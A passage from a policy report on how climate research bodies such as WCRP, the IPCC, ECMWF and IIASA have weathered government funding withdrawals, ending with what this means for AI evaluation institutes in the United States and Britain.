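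WCRP probably depends on WMO more than its budget shows. The budget includes CHF 20,000 for temporary help but nothing for the salaries of its permanent secretariat, which WMO presumably pays as host. WMO also keeps WCRP's accounts. In May 2025 WCRP couldn't say how much it had spent that year, because WMO's new finance system wasn't fully working.

### Whether the WMO cut was also American

The index treats funders as independent. If WMO paid WCRP less because the United States had not paid WMO, two of the four lines in the table partly reflected the same risk.

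WMO's regular budget comes from assessed contributions, the annual dues that member countries must pay. The Star's *UN weather agency reviews priorities as funding falls short* (2025) reported that members had about CHF 48 million in overdue contributions by the end of August 2025, and that the United States owed more than 30 million of it. Health Policy Watch's *WMO Calls for Countries to Ramp Up Early Warning Systems* reported that the United States had not paid for 2024 or 2025. Together these reports imply that the United States' dues are around CHF 15 million a year, a little over a fifth of total dues.

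WMO avoids naming the country. WMO's *Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) attributes the fall in payments mainly to "delays in payments from one Member". The figures that WMO (2026) gave its members in May, in millions of francs, help to identify it:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old debts that members paid off during the year | 18.2 | 22.5 | 17.9 | 2.7 |
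| Total dues unpaid at the end of the year | 34.1 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 44.3 |

At the end of each year from 2023 to 2025, members still owed about 26% of that year's dues. Until 2025, they paid off a large part of that debt the following year. In 2025 they paid off about CHF 15 million less old debt than in 2024, roughly one year of American dues. The United States most likely used to pay about a year late and then stopped paying.

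The debt has kept growing. By 30 June 2026 members owed CHF 73.2 million, more than a full year's dues, according to WMO (2026).

WMO was expected to cut its payment to WCRP by 35%, well above the American share of WMO's dues, probably because salaries are hard to cut quickly. In 2025 WMO spent its whole staff budget but only 70% of its budget for everything else, saving on travel, consultants and meetings. If a host protects its payroll, a programme that depends on the remaining money can lose a larger share of its funding than the host did.

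Late American dues were probably the main cause of the cut, but some of it might have happened anyway. WMO was reorganising its secretariat at the time, abolishing 68 posts and creating 49 new ones, and expected to save CHF 6 million a year. It gave money as only one of its reasons for reorganising. WCRP has not said why WMO paid less.

If the CHF 112,000 that WMO was expected to cut counts as American money, the US share of WCRP's best-case income rises from 48% to 60%, and the effective number of funders falls from 2.7 to 2.3. Treating WMO and the United States as one funder would lower that number to 1.4, but it would overstate the US share, since other countries owe almost four-fifths of WMO's dues. Anyone planning a shared office for testing AI models would need to make the same check by tracing its funders' money back to the governments that provide it.

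### Owing money and keeping a seat

The United States has not left WMO. At WMO's congress in October 2025, it tried to remove a reference to the Paris Agreement from an important document on greenhouse gases, and other countries refused. A WMO spokesperson, Clare Nullis, nonetheless called the American role "very constructive" and said WMO counted on US support. A member can evidently withhold its dues for some time and still help negotiate the wording of documents.

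WMO suspends the vote of any member that is more than two years behind on its dues. Countries that still owed dues from 2023 lost their votes on 1 January 2026, and those that still owe dues from 2024 would lose theirs on 1 January 2027. This may be why, in June 2026, a member that owed a large share of the debt promised to pay some of it soon. WMO again did not name the member, and expected the payment to ease its cash shortage but not end it.

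Switzerland, WMO's host government, cancelled the 2025 and 2026 repayments on a loan for the headquarters building, which saved WMO CHF 3 million.

### The office that Europe pays for

CMIP's own office avoided these problems because the European Space Agency (ESA) pays for it. With one payer, the office's H is 1, the worst possible score. But many European governments fund ESA, so no single government can stop the money by withholding its share, and the index overstates the office's political exposure. A pooled funder still depends heavily on its largest contributors, however. WMO has 193 members, and it ran short of cash when one of them stopped paying.

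ESA's initial commitment runs out in early 2027, but its recent decisions suggest it will stay. In July 2026, eight months before that commitment ends, it also began co-hosting the office of CORDEX, the regional modelling project, at the same site in England. ESA presented the two offices as a sign of Europe's support for climate modelling.

If ESA stopped hosting the CMIP office, WCRP could not take over, because the office costs roughly twice WCRP's entire worst-case income for 2026. The CMIP Panel and the modelling centres could carry on, but in the middle of a round, with IPCC deadlines approaching, CMIP would lose the staff who coordinate dozens of groups. Another host would need to find the money and hire staff, preferably before the current team left.

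Much of CMIP's other new money is European as well. In April 2026 John Dunne, the panel's co-chair, listed a contract from the EU's Copernicus service to extend the historical forcings, along with two large EU research projects in which CMIP has a substantial role. CMIP's exposure to political decisions is therefore shifting from Washington to Europe. European funding looks safe at the moment, but few people in 2020 would have worried about NOAA's research office. Some American money remains, as NASA and ESA are to share the cost of the office for GEWEX, WCRP's project on the water cycle.

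WCRP is also looking for private donors. It has been preparing a pitch to the finance industry that focuses on CMIP and CORDEX, because investors already use climate projections to price risk. Every donor must first pass WMO's checks, even if the money goes through another institution. Many of WCRP's scientists find these checks too burdensome, while some asked how WCRP would prevent donors from gaining undue influence. WCRP has agreed to look at simpler checks for small sums.

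### How the United States left the IPCC

The United States broke with the IPCC in stages, and the formal announcement came near the end. In late February 2025, shortly before governments met in Hangzhou, China, to plan the next reports, the administration barred US officials from attending. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, it was the first such session the United States had missed since the panel was founded in 1988. American delegates also stayed away from the sessions in Lima in October 2025 and Bangkok in March 2026.

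NASA ended its contract for the support staff of Working Group III, the part of the IPCC that assesses how to reduce emissions, and abolished the post of NASA chief scientist. Katherine Calvin, who held that post, was also co-chair of the working group. She lost her job at NASA but remained co-chair, a position the US government had no power to abolish. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said he saw "no route to her leaving".

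On 7 January 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum formally ordering federal agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) defines withdrawal from United Nations bodies as "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities to the extent permitted by law". The memorandum needed a definition because many of these bodies are offices or programmes inside the UN, with no separate membership for a country to give up.

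The White House put the IPCC on its separate list of organisations outside the UN, although WMO and the UN Environment Programme created it. Read strictly, the definition therefore doesn't cover the IPCC. This makes little practical difference, because the IPCC has no procedure for leaving. Any member of the UN or WMO may take part, and the United States still belongs to both. A government that wants to leave stops sending delegates, nominating authors and paying, and the United States stopped doing all three in 2025.

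The order still matters to federal scientists because it applies to every agency and declares that participating in the IPCC or supporting it in any way is against American interests. A GFDL scientist who wanted to write part of an IPCC chapter during working hours would have to persuade a manager that this was not support. WMO is not on either list, but the president's review of other organisations was still under way when he signed the order.

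Because the United States never formally left the IPCC, a later president could return by sending a delegation to the next session. The UN's climate treaty, also on the list, is harder to rejoin. Withdrawal takes effect a year after written notice, and lawyers disagree about whether the Senate would have to approve membership again.

### A gap that other governments could fill

The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions, so the United States broke no rule by giving nothing in 2025. Carbon Brief calculated that the country had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history, some $67 million. That was more than four times as much as the European Union, the next-largest direct contributor.

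The American withdrawal left an annual gap of around $2 million in the IPCC's operating budget of about $9 million, according to *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*, a news article republished by e-mc2.gr. The IPCC is covering the gap from its trust fund, which has lost about 30% of its value in recent years, partly because of uneven payments from other countries. Skea said that the panel should have enough money to finish the current reports, a cycle that runs to 2029, and that the risk lay in the "worst-case" forecasts.

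Skea's calm seems justified for now. Five or six countries could close the gap by giving less than half a million dollars each, and other countries stepped in when the first Trump administration cut its payments in 2017. They have been slower this time. In October 2025 the IPCC warned of an "accelerating decline" in contributions, and five months later it was still spending its reserves.

If IPCC funding ran short, scientists from poorer countries would probably suffer first. Governments usually pay for their own authors' travel, but the IPCC supports authors from developing countries. Developing and emerging economies supply 51% of the authors in this cycle, their first majority. American authors have found private donors to pay for their travel, so the effects of an American decision could fall mainly on researchers in other countries.

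### American authors without a government behind them

The State Department normally runs the process for nominating American authors to the IPCC, but it cancelled the process in 2025 as the IPCC's deadline approached. Ten American universities could still nominate authors themselves because they hold observer status at the IPCC. In late February and early March, they set up a nominations website with the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*.

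Inside Climate News counted 46 American researchers among the 664 authors chosen for the three main reports, more than from any other country. Carbon Brief counted 55 people affiliated with US institutions, probably including foreign scientists who work in the United States.

The IPCC's fifth round of reports, finished in 2014, had 210 American authors. Little of the sharp fall since then seems to be the present administration's doing. Pamela McElwee of Rutgers University, who helped run the nominations, said that this round had as many Americans as the previous one. She wasn't worried about the longer decline, because it had made room for scientists from other countries.

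Once chosen, authors have to attend several meetings over a few years. The US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, a group of universities and research institutions, has been raising money for travel, and several foundations have contributed. The five American authors working on a special report on cities, due in 2027, have been able to attend its meetings in person.

The network could work this quickly because the IPCC's rules already let observers nominate authors. If the rules had let only governments nominate them, the same universities could have raised just as much money and still had nobody on the list.

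### What universities and foundations cannot replace

A foundation can buy a plane ticket for a scientist at GISS or GFDL, but only the scientist's agency can permit the trip. The substitute network therefore works best for people at universities. McElwee worried most that the government might tell selected authors what they were allowed to do.

A university also cannot take the government's place when the IPCC approves a report. Scientists write each report, which has a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates must reach consensus on every sentence of the draft summary, while the authors attend to make sure the wording still matches the science. Observers can attend, but they cannot approve or block a sentence. The American government will have no say in the wording unless it returns.

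Some people might welcome that, since a hostile delegation could spend days weakening the text. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, made a similar argument about the UN climate talks, saying the Trump team "would have only messed things up". But Sue Biniaz, a former US climate negotiator, said the United States had often acted as a broker in those talks, and its absence might make agreement harder.

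Events at the IPCC so far give more support to Biniaz. The governments that met in Bangkok without the Americans could not agree on a timetable for the main reports, a failure that observers called unprecedented at this stage. This shows that the panel's disputes don't depend on the United States attending, though it doesn't prove that an American delegation would have helped.

The approval process also commits governments to the result. A minister who objects to an IPCC finding has to explain why the country's own delegates accepted it. An American official in 2029 will be able to say truthfully that the United States never agreed to the summary, no matter how many American scientists helped write the report.

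## How other scientific institutions have survived a government's withdrawal

American researchers could take part in the IPCC without their government's help because the panel's rules already let universities nominate authors. Other scientific institutions have lost a government's money or membership since the 1980s, and most of the survivors also relied on something they already had, such as a treaty or a second funder. Failures are harder to find because institutions that close stop publishing reports, so any collection of cases makes recovery look more likely than it is.

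### Public protest in Australia

In February 2016 Larry Marshall, the chief executive of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, announced deep cuts to its climate research. He wrote to staff that CSIRO's models and measurements had helped to prove that the climate was changing. "That question has been answered," he wrote, according to The Conversation, and the new question was what to do about it. He wanted CSIRO to work on reducing emissions and adapting to a warmer climate instead, so he was changing its remit as well as cutting research. Sustainability Matters' *CSIRO ordered to backflip on climate science* links the cuts to the loss of A$110 million from CSIRO's budget in 2014.

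CSIRO as a whole expected to lose 350 jobs over two years. The first plan would have removed 100 of its 140 climate scientists, according to a senator's speech in the Australian Greens' *CSIRO cuts were ill-considered and must be reversed*. A Senate committee heard that managers had consulted hardly anyone and had not involved CSIRO's board. The Greens opposed the government of the day, but condemnation of the cuts went well beyond the party. CSIRO soon lowered the number of climate jobs at risk to 70, The Canberra Times reported. Within three months of the first announcement, CSIRO promised a national climate research centre with 40 full-time staff. Within six months, the science minister, Greg Hunt, had ordered it to make climate science a central focus again.

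The official figures show a less complete recovery. CSIRO planned 74 redundancies in its oceans and atmosphere division and reduced them to 54, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Senate Estimates Questions on Notice*. Of the people it had dismissed by then, 29 worked in climate science, and their redundancies cost A$2.9 million, or about A$99,500 each. CSIRO also gave the Parliament of Australia its staff numbers, in full-time posts:

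| | June 2015 | June 2016 | March 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate science | 141 | 139 | 106 |
| Whole oceans and atmosphere division | 379 | 386 | 343 |

Climate science lost almost a quarter of its posts between June 2016 and March 2017, a period that includes the minister's order. CSIRO expected its new climate centre to grow to 131 people. If that figure covers the same teams as the table, the centre would still have had fewer staff than the climate teams had in 2015.

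Even so, CSIRO had planned to cut 100 climate scientists and lost about 35, and the protest probably explains most of the difference. The rescue did not reduce CSIRO's political exposure, because it relied on an elected minister overruling the agency's managers, and a minister who can order climate research can also order the agency to stop it.

### A second ministry in Britain

The Met Office Hadley Centre in Exeter is Britain's main climate modelling centre. The Ministry of Defence, which owned the Met Office, was for years the centre's largest customer. In June 2009 the ministry stopped paying for climate research to concentrate on "current operations", according to *UK climate change funding cut by 25%* (2009), a blog's copy of an article from the technology news site The Register. *Funding cut for UK climate research* (Nelson, 2009) reproduces a *Nature* report that put the loss at £4.3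 million, a quarter of the Met Office's money for climate research.

Martin Parry, a climate scientist who had worked at the Met Office, called the news "a shock". That October the Conservative defence spokesman, Liam Fox, suggested that his party might also cut the Met Office's remaining defence funding if it won the next election. The Register (2009) quoted him asking whether the ministry's assets "deliver anything for the front line".

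The replacement money came from elsewhere in government. In 2010 John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser, reviewed the Hadley Centre and recommended steadier funding and more computing power. In April 2012 a government led by Fox's party committed almost £50 million to the centre's research until 2015, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The government added a little over £11 million for supercomputing and presented it as a response to Beddington's review.

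If £4.3 million was a quarter of the climate research money, the total was about £17 million a year. The £50 million, spread over three years, is nearly the same amount per year. The centre therefore seems to have regained roughly its old budget, without adjusting for inflation, almost three years after the cut.

The Hadley Centre recovered because a second ministry needed its results. Greg Barker, the minister who welcomed the new money, was responsible for energy and climate change, and the Met Office says a third department, for science, funds the programme today. Having several potential funders within one government helps when a single ministry changes its priorities, but it would not help much if the prime minister wanted the work to end. The four American modelling groups answer to four different agencies, and the White House has still tried to close, cut, break up or redirect each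 of them.

### A treaty for weather forecasting

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) belongs to a group of states and runs global forecasting models for them from its headquarters near Reading, England. Its *Amended Convention Establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2005) sets out who pays, who decides and what happens when a government leaves.

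Each member pays according to the size of its economy. The council, which represents the member states, revises these shares every three years, using average national income over the latest three years for which statistics are available. Once the council adopts a budget, every member is legally bound to pay its share. If the council doesn't agree on a budget in time, the centre may spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month, and members must keep paying. American agencies have no such automatic rule and depend on Congress to pass a stopgap law.

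Each state has one vote, but a budget needs the support of two-thirds of the members, who must together provide at least two-thirds of the contributions. Small states therefore cannot impose a budget on the large ones that pay for most of it. On the provisional scale drawn up when the centre was founded, Germany would have paid 21.12%, France 19.75% and Britain 16.66%, so any two of them could have blocked a budget. A member loses its vote if it owes more than its dues for the current year and the previous one combined.

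A withdrawal takes effect at the end of the second financial year after the year in which a government gives notice. A government that gave notice in December 2026 would leave at the end of 2028, and one that waited until January 2027 would leave at the end of 2029. A departing government must help pay for everything the centre committed to before the withdrawal took effect, and it loses its claim to the centre's assets. It must also pay compensation for any property the centre loses on that government's territory.

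One clause works in the opposite direction. The centre must dissolve if withdrawals raise the other members' contributions by a fifth, unless the remaining members vote to keep it. If the departing states paid a share *s* of an unchanged budget, the others' payments would be multiplied by:

1 / (1 − *s*)

This reaches 1.2 when *s* is one-sixth, or about 16.7%. On the founding scale, a German or French exit would have triggered the clause. A British exit would have raised the others' payments by 19.99%, just short of the threshold. The clause protects finance ministries from an open-ended bill, but it also allows one large member's departure to lead to a vote on the centre's future.

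The convention protects the staff too. The director-general and other officials may not take instructions from any government, and the centre may not reserve a post for a particular country's nationals. The centre has legal personality in every member state, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court there. A protocol to the convention and an agreement with the host government set out its immunities. Such immunities usually keep police, courts and tax officials away from an organisation's premises and records. NASA could order GISS out of its offices because GISS is part of NASA, but no British ministry has that authority over ECMWF.

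None of this can make a government pay on time. A government that didn't pay ECMWF would lose its vote, face binding arbitration and perhaps be expelled, but the centre would be short of cash in the meantime, as WMO has been.

Treaties also differ in how much notice they require before a member can leave. The Inter-American Institute for Global Change Research (IAI), one of the 66 bodies in President Trump's withdrawal memorandum of January 2026, is also treaty-based. When it received the memorandum, the IAI noted that a member can leave six months after giving notice (IAI, 2026). ECMWF would have between two and three years to prepare for a member's withdrawal.

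The drawback of a treaty is that it is hard to change. ECMWF's members began discussing changes to their convention in 2002, Norway formally proposed amendments in February 2004, and the council adopted a final version in April 2005. Every member then had to accept it in writing. The UK government's *Amending Protocol* (2006) records that the changes were still not in force in June 2006.

### New sites in Italy and Germany

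ECMWF now has sites in three countries, and Brexit explains only one of the moves.

Britain had provided the headquarters rent-free for 40 years, as ECMWF (2017) acknowledged, but the computer hall there was no longer adequate. Seven member states offered to host a new one. According to ECMWF's *Press kit* (2017), the council chose Bologna on 1 March 2017 and authorised the agreements on 22 June. The BBC's *Weather supercomputing ‘heads to Italy’* reported that Italy's bid included a new €50 million building on the site of an old tobacco factory, where the next supercomputer was due to run from 2020. ECMWF's *First step in new international investment in Bologna* quotes the centre's director-general, Florence Rabier, as saying that the hall's shortcomings had been clear "for a while", which suggests that the move was not a response to the Brexit referendum, held just over eight months before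 the council's choice.

ECMWF's office in Bonn was a direct result of Brexit. ECMWF is separate from the European Union, so Britain could leave the EU and remain a full member of ECMWF. However, the EU had become a major customer, especially through its Copernicus service, and EU funding rules restrict where the work can take place. ECMWF said its core activities were unaffected but that it had to move EU-funded work to a suitable location, according to Research Professional News' *Satellite office will ensure EU funds can flow to intergovernmental body*.

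ECMWF's council chose Bonn on 9 December 2020, and the office opened on 13 September 2021. A purpose-built complex on German government land was due to follow in 2026, according to ECMWF's *Bonn, Germany* (2020). The headquarters stayed in England. Britain renewed its offer to build a new headquarters the day after the council's decision, according to the University of Reading's *UK Government renews offer to build new ECMWF headquarters* (2020).

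The treaty protected ECMWF's membership and forecasts from Brexit, but not its income from an outside customer that set its own rules. The centre kept that income because it could open an office in another member state within nine months.

ECMWF has its headquarters in Reading, its supercomputer in Bologna and its EU-funded programmes in Bonn, so the sites are not backups for one another. If Italy obstructed the Bologna site, staff in Reading and Bonn would still have their offices but probably not enough computing power to run the forecasts. Dividing the work this way reduces Britain's leverage over the centre but gives some to Italy and Germany.

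### When the members agree with each other

A treaty limits what one member can do alone but does little to restrain members acting together, as Russian scientists found at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

Russia had been an observer on CERN's council since 1991 but was never a member of CERN. It had contributed to the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main particle accelerator, under agreements that began in 1996. Its institutes took part under a five-year cooperation agreement that would renew automatically unless either side gave notice at least six months before it expired.

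CERN suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That June the council considered a resolution on the future of the International Cooperation Agreement. CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) states that the resolution needed the votes of two-thirds of all member states. In December 2023 the council decided to let the agreements with Russia and its ally Belarus lapse. The agreement with Belarus was to end on 27 June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November 2024 (CERN, 2023). CERN made one exception and kept working with a nuclear physics laboratory (Physics Today, *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*, 2024).

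CERN's members let their agreement with Russia expire rather than break it, so Russian institutes kept their formal place for 33 months after the invasion and had almost a year's notice of the end. The members still excluded them because of the Russian government's conduct, not the quality of Russian physics. A scientist's place at a treaty body therefore depends on how the member governments collectively regard their own government. Many people will think CERN's decision was right, and an institution that never excluded anyone would have its own problems.

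### A seat that did not belong to the government

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, studies problems that cross borders, such as energy, climate and population. At the end of 2025 its 19 members included organisations from Russia and Ukraine, and from Iran and Israel, according to IIASA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

IIASA's members are academies, research councils and similar bodies rather than states, although governments supply much of the money. The founders chose this form in 1972 because West Germany and the United States would not sign an intergovernmental agreement that included an organisation from East Germany, which neither recognised. The choice had nothing to do with withdrawals. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald 1998) tells the story from the American side. McDonald worked at IIASA, so he had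 reason to present it as a success, but he also documents what went wrong.

The American and Soviet members were each to pay a third of the budget, and the other ten founding members were to split the remaining third equally. By the calculation used earlier for WCRP, funding was as concentrated as if only about 4.3 members had shared the budget equally.

In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed to halve the budget of NSF's international division, which then dropped IIASA. Congress restored the money for 1982. The administration removed it again from its 1983 request, citing national security as well as its earlier objections about other priorities, Soviet reciprocity and research quality. Congress disagreed with the earlier objections but left the question of security to the president. In March 1982 the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, suggested that the National Academy of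 Sciences, which held the American seat, give notice that it would withdraw. The academy did so, and its membership ended that December.

By then a replacement was ready. Former IIASA directors, lawyers and other supporters had formed a planning group in December 1981. When they failed to change the administration's mind, they looked for another American member and for private money. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, an independent learned society in Massachusetts, agreed to take the seat. The councils of the two academies and IIASA passed matching resolutions, and the transfer took effect on 1 January 1983. Neither the National Academy nor the administration obstructed the transfer.

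The United States kept its seat but paid much less. The American Academy raised $1.15 million for 1983, 57% of its dues, which implies full dues of about $2.0 million. The Soviet member paid $1.92 million. Meadows, an American environmental scientist writing at the time, put the cancelled American funding at $2.3 million. McDonald's figures are probably more reliable for 1983, because they come from a detailed history and agree with each other.

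### How one withdrawal spread

Other members wondered why they should pay in full when the Americans did not. The Soviet Union decided at a high level to leave, but IIASA's Soviet supporters persuaded senior officials to reverse the decision. French support began a long decline, and France lost its membership in 1993. By 1987 the American member was paying about half of what it owed, and most East European members had reduced their hard-currency payments in proportion. IIASA's council then rewrote its scale of contributions to match what members were paying.

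Britain's attempt at the same rescue failed. The Royal Society, its national academy of sciences, gave up the British seat, citing the American withdrawal and a "lack of intellectual merit" in IIASA's research plan. It later retracted its criticism of the plan but never returned. The Fellowship of Engineering, another learned society, agreed to take over if it could find the money, but it could not, and Britain's membership ended. A British body belongs to IIASA again today, but unlike the United States, Britain had a gap in its membership.

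The rules were the same for both countries, so the difference probably came from money and preparation. The American group started a year before the seat became vacant. It could also approach companies that already knew IIASA through a programme for American industry set up in 1979. That programme closed after the White House withdrew its support, but some of its corporate donors kept paying towards membership.

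The federal government resumed funding slowly and with conditions. From 1984 the State Department allowed support for individual projects, subject to a security review. In October 1985 the American Academy applied for $500,000 for six projects, and the National Security Council rejected the application 17 months later. Later applications did better, but each took more than a year. In 1989 the Academy said it would give up the seat unless the government restored full support for the dues by the end of the year.

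On 28 December 1989 President George H. W. Bush's science adviser, Allan Bromley, told the Academy that the president wanted the United States to take part in IIASA. The government would pay for a research programme but not for membership dues alone, and it wanted the research to focus on global environmental change and the former communist economies. IIASA adopted a plan centred on those subjects in June 1991. Other members liked them too, so the US government did not simply dictate the plan, but a large funder that may return is in a good position to influence the agenda.

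The United States went about ten years without paying its full share to IIASA, but an American sat on the institute's council throughout. Full federal funding resumed in 1992, and the National Academies took the seat back in 2003, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*.

### The American seat today

The American membership of IIASA most likely passed from the National Academy of Sciences to NSF in 2026. IIASA still listed the Academy as its American member on 31 December 2025, and wrote in its account of that year's diplomatic work that NSF "will become" the new member. IIASA's member page, *United States of America*, now names NSF. The National Academies' *U.S. Committee for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)* still describes the older arrangement, but IIASA's own page is the better guide.

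The change may bring steadier money, but it removes much of the protection that worked in 1982. The Reagan White House could stop the funding, but it could only suggest that a private academy resign. NSF is a federal agency, and in the NCAR case it carried out a plan that came from the White House budget office. A president who now wanted the United States out of IIASA would be dealing with a single agency as both the member and its main funder. A private academy might step in again, but it would first have to persuade IIASA to accept it and then find the money for the dues.

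IIASA could not easily absorb another loss of income. Its income from members fell by 22% in 2025, from €11.4 million to €8.9 million. The income statement does not show which members paid less. Income from contracts and grants rose by €4.5 million, which more than covered the fall, and staff accepted temporary sacrifices to help stabilise the finances. China will double its contribution from 2026, which will replace some of the lost income but make IIASA more dependent on China. The institute ranks disruption from outside financial and political decisions as its greatest risk.

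Private members can also leave. The National Academy of Sciences withdrew from the International Union of Biological Sciences on 1 July 2026 and dissolved the committee that represented American biologists there, according to the National Academies' *U.S. National Committee for the International Union of Biological Sciences (IUBS)*.

### Comparing the devices

| Device | What it protects against | Time to build or take effect | Cost or weakness |
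|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | a cut that its makers will not fight hard to defend | about six months in Australia | staff leave before the reversal, and exposure stays the same |
| Second ministry | one ministry's change of priorities | almost three years in Britain | little use against a whole government |
| Treaty | sudden exit by one member; orders to staff | several years | hard to amend; members can still act together |
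| Contributions by formula | yearly bargaining over shares | negotiated with the treaty | large economies pay most, and the formula cannot force payment |
| Several sites | decisions by one host; funders' rules on location | nine months for an office, about three years planned for a computer hall | new buildings; more host governments to depend on |
| Non-state member | a government giving up its country's seat | about a year, if the rules already allow it | private fundraising, which covered 57% of American dues in the first year |

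Public pressure is the cheapest of these options and the least dependable. It worked in Australia because the government did not strongly want to defend a cut that CSIRO's managers had chosen. Protest is much less likely to succeed against officials who want the research to stop. NSF, for example, announced the supercomputer's transfer without waiting for comments from NCAR's defenders.

As a non-state member, the American Academy kept the country's seat, vote and scientists' access, but it could not replace the government's money. A treaty like ECMWF's secures money for a few years after a government gives notice, but once the notice expires, the country's scientists no longer have a member to represent them. An institution could use both protections, though none of the institutions described here did.

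ECMWF's exit rules are also less tested than IIASA's arrangement. Brexit provided no test, because Britain stayed a member. Although the rules look strong, a government angry enough to leave might also refuse to pay for its last two years, and arbitration would take time. IIASA survived the withdrawal of one of its two largest funders, though with less money and two fewer members.

Most of these arrangements take longer to set up than a government takes to withdraw. The talks that created IIASA lasted six years. ECMWF's members spent more than four years discussing, adopting and ratifying a set of amendments without bringing them into force. But the United States stopped taking part in the IPCC within weeks of a new president taking office. The American Academy could act within a year only because IIASA's founders, who were worried about East Germany, had written rules that happened to allow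 it.

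## Which governments and companies can now interrupt AI evaluation

The institutions that test AI models are much younger than ECMWF or IIASA. The first public one opened in 2023, and none has its own treaty. They also need a private company's permission to examine its product, which climate scientists seldom have to ask for.

### What an evaluation needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could break into a company's network. She has to run it many times on practice networks that it did not see in training, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. She also needs computers, colleagues who understand both AI and hacking, a secure place to work and permission to publish. Somebody can take away each of these:

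| Need | Who can withdraw it today |
|---|---|
| Access to the model | the company that owns it, or that company's government |
| Test sets | whoever holds them; a leak can also make them useless |
| Computing | the company, a cloud provider or the evaluator's funder |
| Skilled staff | funders, by cutting pay or posts; AI companies, by hiring them away |
| Security clearance and trust | the company or a government, after a leak or an accident |
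| Right to publish | the company, by contract; a government, over its own institute |

Access is the hardest to replace, and evaluators increasingly want more of it. Until recently, companies often let outsiders test only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught that year's incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which nobody can learn from the model alone.

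Test sets have to stay secret, because a model that has seen the answers in training can score well without having the ability being tested. In July 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, opened a platform that grades models on data it alone provides (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping the data exclusive protects the test, but it also lets NIST end the test by closing the platform.

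Security problems can interrupt an evaluation without any political motive. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers while testing OpenAI models' hacking abilities. Attack code had been available on the public internet from a server involved in the incident, though the setup did not work. The institute stopped the related evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. Evaluators are also targets. METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A worse breach would give a company a good reason to end an evaluator's access, or an excuse to do so.

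### The American centre

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in late 2023, after an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new remit was to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. That last duty is in tension with a role in shared evaluation, since a foreign partner may want the results in order to regulate.

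The centre now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes its state in November. The centre receives $10 million a year. Its director was hired in April and fired within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

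Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become the centre's informal supervisor. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, reports that about six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science policy director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. It adds that the administration now planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

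Supporters of the change say it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. That is possible, as $10 million is very little for this work. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry. They have not pointed to an altered finding, but outsiders could not detect one while the centre publishes nothing. Like GISS, CAISSI is part of a federal agency, so it cannot sue as UCAR did.

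The centre relies on companies' consent to test their models. It signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework on 3 August 2026 but did not disclose the document, the measures it uses or its starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later reported that the framework was still unpublished. In September leading companies signed a separate voluntary pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The administration has not said how it will check that they do. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's outputs on "institutional faith", and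 the same objection applies to a testing framework that the public cannot read.

### The British institute, the EU office and the network

Britain's institute has fared much better. The government opened it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, including cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Its chair at the time, Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the start, so the new name probably changed its public image more than its daily work. Still, the decision not to focus on bias was a loss for researchers who had hoped Britain would test AI models for discrimination.

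The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no law establishes it. Another minister could rename it again, cut its budget or close it without Parliament voting on whether to keep it. The institute also cannot force a company to hand over a model, so it can test the leading American models only if the companies cooperate and the US government does not object.

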